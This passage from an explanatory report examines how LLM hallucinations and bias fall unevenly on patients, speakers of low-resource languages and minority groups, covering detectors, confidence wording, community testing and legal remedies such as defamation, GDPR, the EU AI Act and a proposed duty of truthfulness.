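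Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds no clear answer, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. Searches will fail in this way more often for people who ask about poorly documented subjects.

In *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) tested whether retrieval reduces racial bias in medical answers. They took ten real emergency cases, changed only the patient's race, and asked five models for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. They compared where the experts' top three diagnoses ranked in those lists. Grok 3 showed eight statistically significant differences by race, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed none.

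The researchers next gave DeepSeek V3 a web search and a database of real cases with experts' lists of diagnoses. The average difference in rank between racial groups fell from 0.26 to about 0.16, on a scale from 1 to 11, but not every measure improved. Because DeepSeek V3 had shown so little bias at the start, we can't tell from this experiment whether retrieval would help a more biased model. The database also held the same kind of expert lists that the researchers used to judge the answers, and a patient with an unusual illness might have no close match in the database.

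In another task, Xing and Gouliev told the models to follow real disease statistics and avoid stereotypes when inventing patients. The racial mix of the invented patients still differed significantly from that of real patients for every model and all ten diseases.

### Error detectors in low-resource languages

Developers can also run a detector that flags probable hallucinations before the user sees them. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on answers from four open models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One detector was a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity. The other two compared several answers to the same question and treated disagreement as a sign of a probable hallucination.

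The detectors' performance fell much less than the models' outside English. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 77% in English, about 28% in Bengali and about 26% in Urdu. The classifier's score, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell only from 79 in English to about 74 in Bengali and 70 in Urdu. It fell further on harder academic questions, to about 62 on the humanities in Bengali. Datta and colleagues suggest that detection declines less because the classifier only has to choose between "right" and "wrong", while the model has to produce the answer.

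The result depended on training the classifier in the language it was tested in. When it was trained only on English answers, its scores on the capitals questions fell close to chance in Hindi and Urdu. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss. A developer who wants a detector for Wolof therefore probably needs a collection of Wolof answers marked as right or wrong, and few such collections exist for small languages.

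A detector that works equally well in every language would miss more errors in languages where the model makes more. The largest model, Llama 70B, answered 86% of the capitals questions correctly in English and about 37% in Bengali. If a detector caught 70% of the wrong answers in both languages, it would miss 42 in every 1,000 English answers and 189 in every 1,000 Bengali ones. It would also flag 441 of those Bengali answers, and the chatbot would have to withhold them or replace them with better ones.

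### Wording that matches confidence

A chatbot could express doubt about an uncertain answer instead of withholding it. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence came closer to the model's accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the most direct remedy for the illusion of expertise, because it changes the impression the answer makes.

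Wording that conveys a model's confidence may help least in the languages with the most errors. In Grimbly's test, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in only 54% of pairs in the African languages, compared with 71% in English. Phrases based on that confidence would warn readers about right answers almost as often as about wrong ones. Developers can correct the overall level of confidence, and when Grimbly did this, the average error in the models' confidence fell from 43 percentage points to about 5. A chatbot could then accurately tell a Wolof speaker that most of its answers to such questions are wrong, but it still could not say which ones.

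The phrases also need testing in each language. Rathi and colleagues' Japanese results suggest that a literal translation of "I think" may not work as a warning.

### Tests by the people affected

Developers who test only in English can miss errors in other languages. Researchers connected with Masakhane, a community that works on African languages, helped produce tests such as IrokoBench, which Grimbly used. From the smallest to the largest of five Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on these questions rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, where random guessing would score 25%. Most speakers of those languages would have noticed little improvement.

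Grimbly also tested three models that developers had adapted for African languages. These models scored no better than chance even in English, so a model's stated purpose can't replace testing either.

Translators produced IrokoBench's exam questions from English originals, so the questions can show that a model fails in Yoruba but not whether it can answer what Yoruba speakers want to ask. Translation can also change a question's meaning. When Datta and colleagues prepared their test, some translation systems turned the company name Future Shop into a Hindi phrase for "shop of the future". Native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu on the team checked samples of the final questions and judged about 90% of the translations correct.

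People who know a language well can also find faults that no answer key covers, as Kevin Lewis did when he objected to the premise of a book of Cree adjectives. A test that asked models to translate a list of English adjectives would have repeated the book's mistake.

This was a review of one book, not a systematic evaluation of a model. A better test would let members of a community write the questions, judge the answers and decide which errors matter most. Researchers could then run a standard test on the same model and count the errors that only the community found.

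### Legal claims by individuals and groups

Tests and safeguards can prevent errors, but someone must correct those that remain. People may be able to sue for defamation if a chatbot makes a false and damaging statement about them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes two possible examples. ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered his children, and it wrongly included an American law professor in a list of scholars who had sexually harassed someone, citing a nonexistent newspaper report.

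Defamation claims can fail even when the statement is clearly false. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a court in Georgia rejected his claim against OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer.

Groups face a more basic obstacle, because a claimant usually has to show that readers would take the statement to be about them personally, which is possible in a small group but not in a large one. In 1952, staff of the Neiman-Marcus department store sued over a book's claims about their sexual conduct. A federal court in New York let 15 of the store's 25 salesmen continue their case but dismissed the claim of 30 of its 382 saleswomen. A false statement about Roma people or Black patients refers to millions of people, so individual members normally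 cannot sue. Some countries punish incitement to hatred against groups, but those laws don't cover a calm, false statement about lung capacity.

Data-protection law is more useful for errors in records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. A patient whose medical letter contains an invented drug habit can ask for a correction without proving any loss. But personal data must relate to an identifiable person, so the right does not cover a false account of Kurdish history. People also have to know that a record exists before they can ask for a correction, and asylum applicants may not know that their files contain AI-written summaries.

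According to Li and colleagues, data-protection authorities in several countries treat accuracy as a central defence against hallucinations. The Swedish authority's guidance mentions retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to achieve it. These measures are sensible, but thresholds can reduce service to the groups a model has the least information about, and an authority that checks only accuracy would not notice that reduction.

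Discrimination law can protect a group even without an individual victim. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Belgian employer's public announcement that his firm would not hire immigrants was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. A public equality body had brought the case.

However, discrimination law covers how employers, landlords and services treat people, not whether statements about those people are true. It might apply to a city chatbot that serves disabled residents much worse than others, a problem New York's auditors suspected but did not measure. It would be much harder to use against a chatbot that describes an invented Kurdish uprising to a student in Ohio.

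Regulators can use consumer law against businesses that mislead their customers. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that required DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. Such action helps people who could not afford to sue. But consumer law protects customers, and the tenants whom New York's chatbot put at risk were not using it.

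### EU rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which can include some medical AI. Xing and Gouliev explain that these duties cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The high-risk list also includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications or decide on benefits. But the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, and the developer of a summary tool might argue that this exemption applies. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

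Compensation rules are changing sooner. A revised EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and damage to property, so it might help a patient harmed by a wrong dose from a medical app. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a benefit someone misses because of a wrong deadline. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

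### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that existing law misses an important kind of harm. They call it "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They consider subtle errors and oversimplifications, which even experts may accept, more dangerous than obvious hallucinations. Each may do little harm alone, but together they gradually make public knowledge less accurate and less varied.

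They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law. Most apply to particular professions, sectors or state bodies, and few apply to private companies. The most promising precedent they found was a German case about Google's autocomplete, which had linked a businessman's name with Scientology and fraud. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for such suggestions, but only if it failed to act after learning of the violation.

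Wachter and colleagues would go further and require developers to reduce careless speech in general-purpose models and the commercial products built on them. Developers would have to draw on varied and representative sources and use open, democratic processes to bring their models closer to the truth. This duty could cover false claims about a group even if no member could sue for defamation. It would also place the burden on developers, whereas under the German ruling someone has to find and report the false statement, which is difficult for people who never see what a chatbot tells others about them.

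The hardest part would be deciding what counts as true. Before 2023, a developer who followed mainstream medical guidance would have given lower normal values for lung function for Black patients, so a duty to follow authoritative sources could have required the error that patients needed protection from. Varied sources might have helped, because some researchers already disputed the adjustment for race. But patients can't tell from a list of conflicting sources which values to use, and a court would need a way to decide when a developer had done enough.

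Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the main goal of regulation. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which more accurate models cause new harm because people trust them more and check them less. They want regulators also to require that chatbots express uncertainty and let users see what an answer is based on, though they do not oppose better accuracy. Their disagreement with Wachter and colleagues is limited, since both papers reject the idea that output is true just because it matches a set of reference answers.

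Greater trust in a more accurate model may not outweigh the benefit of its fewer errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people already accepted 78% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources. Even if greater trust raised this to 100%, a model that gave a quarter fewer wrong answers would still mislead people less often per question. Total harm could still rise if people also asked the better model many more questions, or took more serious problems to it.

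Their other argument is more convincing. A text can mislead through emphasis, omission or tone without containing a false statement, and a test of accuracy will not detect this. Google's answers about being alone with an Algerian or an Italian, for example, might each pass a fact-check.
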